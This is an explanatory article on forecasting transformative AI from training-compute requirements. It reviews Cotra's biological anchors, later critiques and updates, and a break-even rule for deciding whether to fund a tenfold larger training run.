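# Expected payoff per additional order of magnitude of training compute

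## Training runs, their cost and the question of when to stop

The expected payoff per additional order of magnitude of training compute is the amount a funder can expect to gain, after costs, by making an AI training run ten times larger than the largest one so far. It depends on the chance that the larger run succeeds where smaller ones failed, the value of success, and the price of the run. The chance is the hardest of these to estimate, because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the world economy. The best-known set of guesses runs from about 10^28 arithmetic operations to about 10^41.

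Those guesses come from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who wanted to forecast when such an AI might arrive. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) had to estimate how much developers would spend on a single run. She based that estimate on what large projects had cost in the past, and did not estimate what a run of that size would be worth to whoever paid for it.

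### One run in operations and dollars

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. During training, a computer feeds the network an enormous number of examples and adjusts the parameters to make later guesses slightly better. Karnofsky calls this "a massive amount of trial-and-error" in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of Cotra's report for lay readers. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication done by a chip.

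Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took on the order of 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the cost of such a run from the price and speed of its chips. The V100 chips that trained GPT-3 cost about $9,000 each and could in theory perform 112 trillion operations a second. If a chip achieves 35% of that speed in practice and its owner replaces it after two years, it delivers about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP over its life, or about 2.7 × 10^17 for each dollar of its price. At that rate, GPT-3 used up roughly $1.1 million of hardware, and electricity added about $167,000. The true cost of such a run could be five times higher or lower, and the estimate leaves out salaries, failed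 experiments and smaller test runs.

At GPT-3's prices, a training run with ten times its compute would have cost $11 million, and one with a hundred times its compute would have cost $110 million. Five tenfold increases would bring the cost to $110 billion, and a sixth would bring it to $1.1 trillion, nearly 5% of US GDP in 2021. If a developer does a run at each scale, the last run accounts for about 90% of the total cost.

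The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time for two reasons. Chips get cheaper, so a dollar buys more FLOP, and researchers find better training methods, so a given number of FLOP achieves more. The usual way to count the second effect is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If methods have become ten times more efficient since 2020, a run of 10^24 FLOP today achieves what 10^25 FLOP would have achieved in 2020, so its effective compute is 10^25 FLOP. Cotra's main evidence for such gains was a study of image recognition, in which a 2019 network needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than a 2012 network to reach the same accuracy.

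### From a compute requirement to a date

Cotra defines transformative AI (the "TAI" of her title) as AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution, or more precisely, a roughly tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The definition covers only effects, and she explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that it deliberately leaves open whether such a system has feelings or can love. Because the definition is rather abstract, she used a narrower stand-in, a single trained model that would bring about the transition if many copies of it went to work everywhere. Transformative AI could also arrive in other ways, such as through many specialised systems. But training one giant model is a brute-force route that resembles how developers already work, and Epoch AI, in a guide to the report, treats the date estimated for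 this route as a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI by any route.

The stand-in gives the problem a single unknown, the compute requirement: the amount of training compute that would suffice, given the algorithms of a stated year. Cotra did not pick one value for it. She drew up a requirement distribution, which spreads probability over many possible values on a logarithmic scale, and she took her bearings from biology. One hypothesis sets the requirement near the computation that a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32, another near the computation of all nervous systems over the whole of evolution. The hypotheses to which she gave most weight use a formula instead:

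Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10^14, and K·P^α is the number of learning episodes a model of that size needs, with K and α estimated from experiments and theory. H is the length of an episode in subjective seconds, which is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change to it made its performance better or worse. H is about one second for predicting the next word in a sentence, but might be years for running a research project. Cotra named H as her largest source of uncertainty, and varying it moves the median requirement from about 10^31 FLOP to about 10^38.

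She then asked when anyone could afford the requirement, which takes three forecasts:

- **Hardware prices.** The price of a given amount of compute halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million or so.
- **Algorithmic progress.** The compute requirement itself halves every two to three years or so, up to a limit that differs between the hypotheses.
- **Willingness to spend.** This is the most that a company or government would pay for the compute of one training run.

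The largest affordable run in a given year is the dollars available multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. The probability that enough compute is affordable by then is the share of the requirement distribution at or below that size, after the shift for better algorithms. With Cotra's best guesses, this probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded her median to 2050.

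Between 2025 and 2040, spending on her path grows about a hundredfold. The price of compute halves six times, which contributes a factor of 64. If algorithmic progress also halves the compute requirement every 2.5 years, it contributes another factor of 64. Together, these increase effective compute by a factor of about 400,000, or 5.6 orders of magnitude, two of which come from higher spending.

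Cotra called these estimates "very much in flux" in her post announcing the draft, *Draft report on AI timelines*. She wrote in the report that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and her forecast for it turned out to be the least accurate. Astral Codex Ten reports that efficiency grew by about 200% a year, while she had assumed about 30%. Her numbers for hardware and spending were much closer.

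### Cotra's spending path

Cotra gives her reasons for the spending forecast in Part 4 of the report. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, presents them alongside the predictions of a 2022 forecasting tournament. The spending forecast has three phases.

Up to 2025 it climbs steeply, to $1 billion for the compute of the most expensive run. Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished runs of 2020 already cost $2 million to $8 million, and reaching $1 billion meant doubling the outlay roughly every six months. She thought this consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of a company like Google. Enthusiasm for the technology would carry several companies to runs of a few hundred million dollars, in her view, even if they had little more than promising research results to show for it. (In 2022, after a fall in technology shares, she called the billion-dollar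 run somewhat less likely by that date.)

She expected money to become noticeably harder to raise once spending passed $1 billion, and growth in spending to slow to a doubling every two years. She got that rate by working backwards from what a company could spend in 2040. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. Such companies had a market value of about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. A company could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a single risky venture, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion, and the companies would probably grow by 2040. One of them could then put hundreds of billions into a project to train a transformative model. Salaries, data and trial runs would make the whole project cost two to ten times as much as the final run, which left about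 $100 billion for that run.

Doubling spending every two years from $1 billion gives $181 billion in 2040. Epoch AI noticed that Cotra's own spreadsheet used a doubling time of 2.5 years, which gives $64 billion. The difference is small on a scale of tenfold increases.

For the last stretch, she capped spending on a single run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. For the United States in 2021, 1% of GDP was $233 billion. A run that costs $1 billion in 2025 and doubles in cost every two years reaches the cap in about 2042 or 2043. Until then, each tenfold increase in spending takes less than seven years. After that, spending can grow only as fast as GDP, so the next tenfold increase takes 78 years.

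These assumptions change the dates a great deal. The superforecasters in the tournament (people with a strong record of prediction) put the cost of the most expensive run of 2024 at $35 million, which was already too low by 2023. Their forecasts for later years implied that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar fed their forecasts into Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, and slower growth in spending contributed more to the shift than any other input.

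### Precedent and return

*AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the growth in training compute that OpenAI had documented in 2018. It found that if that growth continued, a single leading run would cost more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Assuming that compute per dollar doubled every two years delayed that date only to May 2027. The growth therefore had to slow, but this projection alone doesn't show at what point.

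Cotra based the 1% limit on two state projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* instead uses spending in the single peak year, which it puts at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA in the Apollo years. In today's economy, those shares would be about $122 billion and $244 billion.

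One percent of GDP is less than the total cost of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but more than either cost in its biggest year. However, the 1% covers only the compute for the final run. If the whole project still cost two to ten times as much as that, it would take 2% to 10% of GDP, which is more than the Manhattan Project and possibly more than Apollo.

Neither precedent involves a return on investment. The United States paid for the bomb because of a war and for the Moon landing because of a rivalry, and the two budgets show how much a rich country has been willing to spend on something it badly wanted. The argument for $100 billion in 2040 is similar. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would be an enormous incentive, then estimates how much cash and credit a company could obtain. Her calculation doesn't include the size of the payoff or the odds of success, so her spending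 path would look the same if either were ten times lower.

Cotra acknowledged this when a reader of the draft questioned the ceiling on an online forum. The reader thought it odd to tie spending to one country, since the likely spenders were multinational companies whose fortunes depend on the world economy. She replied that she had considered using world output, but would then have wanted a smaller percentage because there is less coordination at the world scale, and that national GDP offered more reference points. She then described a better method. One could estimate the surplus that a transformative model would create for the whole world, which follows fairly directly from the definition, then assume how much of it the firm that trained the model could keep and how large that firm would be by then. Those figures could be used to calculate how much a rational firm should be willing to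 invest.

The two disagreed about whether real spending would be higher or lower than that figure. The reader expected it to be higher, because the money might come from an exploration or philanthropy budget that nobody expects to pay back on schedule. He pointed out that much of the wealth Microsoft created went to global development, which did nothing for Microsoft's profits. Cotra granted that spending might be irrational but guessed that it would be lower, because the prize could be more profitable than anything before it and a firm might be unable to raise as much money as the prize would justify.

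Neither of them worked out the figure, which depends on three quantities. V is the present value in dollars of success to whoever is deciding, and it is smaller for a firm than for society because customers and competitors take part of the gain. K is the cost of the run under consideration. h is the probability that the next tenfold increase in compute suffices, given that everything smaller has failed. If each tenfold increase has only a modest chance of success and costs ten times as much as the one before, a rational funder should stop at the largest K that the expected payoff, hV, still covers.

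## How experts have spread the odds over compute levels

The chance per tenfold increase, h, is the probability that the compute requirement lies between one and ten times the size of the last run, divided by the probability that it lies above the last run. This is easy to calculate given a probability distribution for the requirement. Cotra's 2020 distribution has the most detailed argument behind it, and later estimates are mostly disagreements with hers.

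### Six anchors and a remainder

She combined six hypotheses, each based on a biological quantity called its anchor. This table shows her medians and weights, which assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation of one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^27, or 10^28 after a discount for small runs | 5% |
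| Short-horizon network | A model somewhat larger than the brain, with learning episodes of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model that runs on as much compute, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes; episodes of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | As for short-horizon, with episodes of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | As for short-horizon, with episodes of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
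| Evolution | The computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | none given | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts with a brain performing 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 operations in total. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because existing models needed far more experience than a person. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained for 10,000 lifetimes. The evolution figure multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^25 operations a second. It assumes that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm and that 10^21 of them were alive at a time.

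Cotra treated the long-horizon network as the naive default. She argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that ordinary training is very inefficient. A person would need about 3,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. Developers would therefore have to train a model for the ability to learn, and the only process known to have produced this ability at a human level is natural selection, which acted over generations lasting months or years. She put an 80% probability on this hypothesis or one requiring less compute being right.

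She also saw several ways to shorten the episodes. People can grade a model's behaviour immediately instead of waiting for its consequences, long chains of reasoning break down into short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. She therefore gave the most weight to the medium-horizon network. Some researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for nearly all the training compute, which would favour the short-horizon network.

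These weights are judgement calls. In one simple model of how training data might divide between quick and slow skills, each timescale, from fastest to slowest, gets a fixed share of the remaining data. The average episode lasts 15 minutes if that share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%.

She had firmer evidence against the genome hypothesis. Mice have about as much genetic information as humans. If the genome determines the cost of training, then a model with a small fraction of a mouse's brainpower that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person should have cost about $2 million to train in 2020. Nobody had built one despite various attempts. Her usual scaling formula puts the cost at $200 million, which would explain why none existed.

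### Levels that had already failed

Some of these hypotheses, especially the lifetime one, put substantial probability on training runs that companies had already done or could easily afford. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP without being transformative, so Cotra set the probability below that level to about zero. She also discounted the range from 10^23 to 10^27, heavily at the bottom and not at all at the top. Hardly anyone had tried runs of that size, but AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and she reasoned that if $30 million or even $1 billion were enough for a transformative model, one of the many companies able to pay that would have done so. The discount removed about 30% of the lifetime curve, about 10% of the short-horizon curve and less than 5% of each of the others. She then rescaled each curve to 100% and took the removed probability into account when she weighted the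 hypotheses.

Untried runs are weaker evidence than failed ones, because treating them as evidence assumes that firms could tell in advance which run would pay off. If firms were as uncertain as Cotra was, they might have declined a $100 million run simply because the odds looked poor, and that decision would be little evidence of how much compute is required.

Cotra told AXRP host Filan that her answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Her distribution has a hump in the middle, whereas an even spread would give each order of magnitude a probability of about 4.5%. Her report shows the distribution as a chart and links to the code that generates it. The next table reconstructs the distribution without that code, and none of its figures appear in her report. It combines her medians, weights and discount, and treats each hypothesis as a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation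 of 4.5 orders of magnitude. With this width, the discount removes about the same share of each curve as she reported.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance per level, as seen in 2020 (computed) | Total chance by the top of the range (computed) | h, average for the range (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^25 | 0.4% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 10^25 to 10^27 | 1.9% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 10^27 to 10^29 | 3.7% | 12% | 4.0% |
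| 10^29 to 10^31 | 5.1% | 22% | 6.0% |
| 10^31 to 10^33 | 6.1% | 34% | 8.2% |
| 10^33 to 10^35 | 6.5% | 47% | 10.5% |
| 10^35 to 10^37 | 6.2% | 60% | 12.5% |
| 10^37 to 10^39 | 5.2% | 70% | 13.9% |
| 10^39 to 10^41 | 4.0% | 78% | 14.3% |
| 10^41 to 10^43 | 2.7% | 84% | 13.2% |
| 10^43 to 10^45 | 1.7% | 87% | 10.6% |

Any single entry could easily be off by a percentage point, because the real curves are somewhat lopsided and differ in width. The median comes out just above 10^35, which agrees with the value *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* gives for her distribution.

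### How failure changes the odds

The chance per level peaks near 10^34, but h keeps rising for another six levels. To see why, suppose a funder is certain that one of 20 levels will suffice and gives each of them 5%. The first run then has a 5% chance. If it fails, the 19 remaining levels hold 95% of the original probability, so the next run has a chance of 5/95, or 5.3%. After five failures h is 5/75, or 6.7%, and after ten it is 5/50, or 10%. If the first 19 runs fail, the twentieth is certain to work. This rise in h comes from eliminating levels, not from the technology becoming more promising, and it depends entirely on the initial certainty that one of the 20 levels would suffice.

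Now suppose the funder thinks it equally likely that every tenfold increase has a 10% chance of success or that no amount of compute will ever be enough. The first run again has a 5% chance of success. Ten failures in a row are certain if scale can't work, but have only a 35% chance of happening if it can. Those failures would therefore lower the probability that scale can work from 50% to 26%, and h would fall to 2.6%. After the same failures, the first funder would put h at 10%.

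h rises from one level to the next as long as the probability per level falls by a fraction smaller than h. A long upper tail eventually breaks this condition. In the reconstruction of Cotra's distribution, this happens around 10^40, where the 10% for "none of these" starts to make up much of the remaining probability. She thought this share could defensibly be as high as 25%, which would make h peak earlier and at a lower value. The tail therefore matters a lot for a decision about a very expensive run, even though it barely affects the median.

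The simplest way to update on a failed training run is to remove all probability up to the largest amount of compute that has failed and rescale the rest. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, object that this makes the probability jump from zero to its full height just above that amount. Most people who had watched 10^25 FLOP fall well short would also doubt slightly larger amounts. Barnett and Besiroglu instead assume that transformative AI has a certain chance of arriving per year at any given scale, and that this rate grows with compute. Epoch AI's version uses an exponent of 0.3, so ten times the compute doubles the rate. It counts eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, all without success. An unsuccessful year at one scale is then only partial evidence against that scale, and weaker evidence against the next one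 up. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that they know of no principled way to do the update, and the exponent is a free choice.

### Estimates that favour smaller runs

Daniel Kokotajlo thought that Cotra had put far too much of her probability on very large runs. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he imagines that a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers a trillion times faster in 2016, and asks what developers would have built by the end of 2020. A run that used 10^23 FLOP in reality would use 10^35 in this world. He sketches five projects:

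- a game-playing model the size of a human brain, trained on the 30,000 games of an online store
- a language model with 10^17 parameters that calls copies of itself to split up and check its work
- a rerun of evolution, with shortcuts to make it about a million times cheaper than Cotra's estimate
- automated engineering that tries out designs in very detailed simulations
- a search through ten billion simulated brains, each of which runs for a year

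He couldn't think how all five could plausibly fall short of transformative AI. His reasoning gave a 99% chance of success by 10^35 FLOP, which he lowered to 90% out of caution. Cotra's distribution gives about 50%. If his 90% is spread evenly over the twelve levels from 10^23 to 10^35, h rises from 7.5% at the first level to 43% at the last. The reconstruction of Cotra's distribution gives 11% at that last level.

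A reviewer liked the question much better than the answers. He wrote that the examples describe what goes into each project and leave readers to infer that such large numbers must produce something amazing. He pointed out that people could already do a smaller version of the second project with GPT-3, and that nobody had shown what it would achieve at any size. Kokotajlo conceded that he had argued for the results only briefly, partly because he was wary of publishing designs for powerful AI. He said he could have made much the same point with six extra orders of magnitude, but not with three.

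Barnett and Besiroglu's method, which they call the Direct Approach, replaces the biological anchors with measurements of language models. It uses a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers add parameters and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the error, L − E, measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing. Every token gives a reader a little evidence about whether a human or a machine wrote the text, and the smaller the difference, the longer the reader needs to be sure:

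k ≈ s × ln(odds) / (L − E)

Here k is the number of tokens a judge must read, the odds are set by the confidence the judge wants (9 to 1 for 90%), and s corrects for human judges noticing less than an ideal judge would. If k exceeds the length of a scientific paper, the model can write papers that experts can't tell from real ones. Barnett and Besiroglu infer that such a model is at least as competent as the scientists it imitates.

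Researchers can test parts of this method, for example by timing how fast people spot machine-written text, but it gives a wide range of answers. With the constants Epoch AI uses, a tenfold increase in compute makes k only about 40% longer, so making k ten times as long requires 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI's staff are 80% confident that the necessary length is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. That range alone spreads the compute requirement over 13 orders of magnitude.

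The result is also a soft upper bound, since a model can be good at a task without imitating people. For example, a program may play excellent Go in a style nobody would mistake for a human's. Epoch AI allows for this by moving every value two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 on the logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30. With this correction and its forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, its model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

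Barnett's own distribution, in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, is narrower than either. He centres it near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and gives it a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. He thought the Direct Approach made it likely that fewer than 10^35 FLOP would be enough for text the length of a scientific manuscript. If his distribution is a bell curve, h is just under 5% for the step from 10^27 to 10^28 and 21% for the step from 10^31 to 10^32. He differs from Cotra partly because he uses a later reference year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, his 10^32 corresponds to about 3 × 10^33 with 2020 algorithms, still nearly two orders of magnitude below her median.

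### Whether the anchors carry any information

Barnett had earlier complained that Cotra's distribution was too wide for him to learn much from it. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, he noted that it gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Her forecasts for hardware, algorithms and spending, however, were single numbers with no uncertainty. Reading the report did not change his view that advanced AI was roughly 10 to 100 years away.

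Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary conversations, starting with one with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations a second, his estimate of the human brain's power, by about 2010, and that strong AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing strong AI. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one with that knowledge. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the last of these, and that being ignorant of any one of them is enough to make the forecast useless. He thinks the brain doesn't show how much computing power is needed, because someone who really understood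 intelligence could build a human-level mind with fewer operations. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do in sequence with far fewer operations.

Karnofsky replied that the anchors are there to bound the date and can't pinpoint it. Cotra's report doesn't assume that developers will use today's methods, and somebody may well find a cheaper route before brute force becomes affordable. Yudkowsky doubted even the bound. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design was a strong contender. Evidence since then has favored Karnofsky on this point. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning.

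A bound is useful to a funder even without the rest of the distribution. Suppose someone accepts only that 10^41 FLOP would be enough with 90% probability. There are 18 tenfold increases between 10^23 and 10^41, so each must have a 5% chance on average, judged before the first one. But the bound doesn't determine how the probability is spread among them, which a firm that can afford only the first six or seven needs to know. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore stronger against h at a particular level than against the average.

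### The 2020 distribution six years later

Cotra revised her estimate in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. One of her reasons was that short-horizon training now looked more likely to suffice, which shifts weight from 10^38 towards 10^31. Other new evidence pointed to higher compute requirements. Cotra also notes there that her formula had training data grow more slowly than the number of parameters N (as N^0.8), whereas DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in proportion. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, this means roughly ten times as much data, and so about one more order of magnitude of compute.

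In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth measurements into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the median from 2043 to 2030. Epoch measured effective compute growing about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If the measured pace held until late 2026, the largest runs have since moved up Cotra's scale by between six and seven orders of magnitude, to about 10^30 FLOP in terms of 2020 algorithms. At the expected pace, they would have reached only about 10^27.

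The reconstruction of Cotra's 2020 distribution gives a 17% chance that 10^30 would be enough to accelerate economic growth tenfold, and a 5% chance for 10^27. Growth has not accelerated tenfold, but the distribution gave that outcome 83%, so this is a weak test. If Kokotajlo's probability is spread evenly, his distribution gave success by 10^30 a slightly more than 50% chance, and the result favours Cotra's distribution by a little under two to one. However, Kokotajlo never said that his probability was spread evenly, and if most of it lay above 10^30, the difference disappears. The result is also provisional for the newest models, which have been in use for months at most, because a change in the growth rate of the whole economy would take longer to show.

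Taken at face value, the failures up to 10^30 change Cotra's weights only modestly. The lifetime hypothesis falls from 5% to 2% and the short-horizon network from 20% to 16%, while "none of these" rises from 10% to 12%. The chance that the next tenfold increase, from 10^30 to 10^31, succeeds is then about 6.5%.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, judges the anchors by the research group METR's measurements of the tasks AI systems can usually complete, ranked by how long they take a skilled person. By early 2026, AI systems had mastered tasks that take seconds, could do some that take hours, and had almost reached those that take a full day. Alexander concludes that this rules out the anchor based on seconds. He also thinks it unlikely that AI will need a horizon of years, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces. If the real threshold is between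 a few weeks and a few months, as the AI Futures team's forecasters guessed, then all three horizons were off by at least a factor of ten.

Cotra's horizon is the length of a learning episode during training, while METR's is the length of the tasks that the finished model can do. Cotra expected that skills from short episodes might carry over to longer tasks, so a model that trained mostly on short episodes and can now work for hours would be some evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis. The compute does count against that hypothesis, because about a third of its probability lay below 10^30 FLOP.

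Alexander doesn't think errors in the anchors mattered much, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out and a model that keeps only the medium-horizon network gives nearly the same dates. He blames the forecast's failure on algorithmic progress and can't tell whether the anchors came out reasonably well through good method or good luck. His point about cancelling holds for the median and for h at the present level, where the medium-horizon network alone gives the step from 10^30 to 10^31 a 7% chance. It fails at higher levels. For the step from 10^40 to 10^41, the medium-horizon network alone gives 33%, while the full mixture gives 14%, because the mixture allows for even evolution's computation not being enough.

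## The break-even calculation for one more tenfold increase

Whether a larger run is worth its price depends on how the chance of success grows with the money spent. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a general answer for problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even roughly. His examples included economical fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture and machine superintelligence.

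### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a threshold, D. Spending D solves the problem completely, and spending any less achieves nothing. The compute requirement is also a threshold of this kind. At a fixed price of compute, ten times the money buys ten times the FLOP, so the same h applies to money and compute.

A planner can estimate D fairly well for a job like giving every child a laptop. Cotton-Barratt is interested in cases where the planner doesn't know even D's order of magnitude. He counts a case as one of these if no tenfold range, from X to 10X, holds more than about 30% of the planner's probability, though the 30% is a convention and he allows for stricter or looser versions. All the distributions for the compute requirement meet this test easily. No tenfold range holds more than 6.5% of the probability in the reconstruction of Cotra's distribution,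 and the most probable range in Barnett's narrower distribution holds about 13%.

Someone this uncertain will have a smooth, wide curve on the logarithmic scale, probably with a single hump. Over a short stretch the curve is nearly flat. Cotton-Barratt therefore replaces it with a box, in which D is equally likely to fall anywhere on the logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

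P = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Every tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount to P, so the expected benefit grows with the logarithm of the money spent. After z dollars have failed, the chance that one more dollar succeeds is

1 / (z × ln(y/z))

This chance falls roughly in proportion to z, and the upper limit y hardly affects it. If y is 11 orders of magnitude above z, h is 1/11, or 9.1%. If y is 14 orders above z, h is 7.1%, so a thousandfold error in y changes h by about a fifth.

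The box is an approximation, though Cotton-Barratt thinks it is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range. He also considers a planner who knows nothing about the scale of D. This leads to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance per extra dollar is α/z, where α is a constant, and h is the same at every level however many runs have failed. An α of 0.022 corresponds to an h of 5%.

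The main objection is that people usually know more about a problem than logarithmic returns assume. In a discussion of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post that builds on the argument, one commenter calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and offers the COVID vaccine as a counterexample. Doubling vaccine funding from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody can distribute billions of doses for $2 million, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about the top of the range. If a planner knows a slow but reliable method that takes 100,000 units, the distribution has a spike there instead of being flat. Cotra's evolution anchor would be such a spike for someone confident that rerunning evolution would produce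 a transformative model.

The problem may also be impossible. Readers raised this about the essay, which also appeared as the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Cotton-Barratt replied that the value of working on a problem is the value it would have if the problem were certainly solvable, multiplied by p, the probability that it is solvable. One reader objected that p falls as attempts fail, and Cotton-Barratt advised using the best current estimate of p for today's decision. This is enough for a funder deciding on a single run, because h already includes the possibility that no amount of compute will solve the problem.

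The 2022 post gives a rough check on the size of h. It treats a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources as normal and argues that nearly all problems worth considering are within a factor of ten of this. An h of 5% is about 1.5% per doubling, near the bottom of that range.

### The stopping rule

Let V be net of any harm the technology might do, and let a failed run be worth nothing. A tenfold larger run is then worth funding on its own if hV > K, so the stopping point is

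K* = hV

This assumes that the funder must choose between a tenfold increase and nothing. A funder who can choose any size should usually buy a smaller run. Let z be the cost of the last failed run. With a flat distribution on the logarithmic scale, a run of cost K succeeds with probability h × log₁₀(K/z), and its expected profit is

hV × log₁₀(K/z) − K

Adding a dollar to K raises the expected payoff by hV/(K ln 10). Profit is greatest where this equals one dollar, which gives

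K* = hV / ln 10 ≈ 0.43 hV

For example, let h be 5%, V be $100 trillion and z be $500 billion. A $5 trillion run has an expected payoff of $5 trillion, so it breaks even on average. A $2.2 trillion run has a 3.2% chance of success and an expected profit of $1 trillion. A run costing hV is the largest tenfold increase that doesn't lose money on average, while a run costing hV/ln 10 has the highest expected profit. If the last failed run had cost more than about $800 billion, no larger run would have a positive expected profit, unless the developer could continue the old run instead of starting again.

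The table gives hV for a range of inputs, with hV/ln 10 in brackets. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, not estimates.

| h | V = $10 trillion | V = $100 trillion | V = $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 billion ($87 billion) | $2 trillion ($870 billion) | $20 trillion ($8.7 trillion) |
| 5% | $500 billion ($220 billion) | $5 trillion ($2.2 trillion) | $50 trillion ($22 trillion) |
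| 15% | $1.5 trillion ($650 billion) | $15 trillion ($6.5 trillion) | $150 trillion ($65 trillion) |

Some of these sums are more than anyone could raise. The largest is over six times US GDP in 2021. For the largest sums in the table, a funder can spend only what it can borrow or tax, and the odds of success hardly matter.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derives the same formula differently. It compares spending a dollar on research now with keeping it for a year. Spending it now gains kB/z, where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, z is total spending, and k is the chance of success per unit of the natural logarithm of spending. Keeping it earns interest at rate i. The two are equal when z = kB/i. Receiving B every year forever has a present value of V = B/i, and k = h/ln 10, so z = hV/ln 10. Cotton-Barratt assumes an interest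 rate of 3% and even odds of success before total effort has grown a thousandfold. This makes k about 1/15 and h about 15%, so total spending should be roughly twice the yearly benefit.

Economists studied the same problem decades earlier in research and development theory. Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, describe a firm that doesn't know how much effort its project will take. They define the completion rate as the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds, given that everything before it has failed. The project can be worth starting only if the reward times the highest completion rate exceeds the cost of a first unit of effort. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, find that such a firm should stop when the product of the completion rate, the progress an extra dollar buys, and the reward has fallen to one. If progress is measured in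 dollars spent, the completion rate is h/(z ln 10), and the stopping point is again hV/ln 10.

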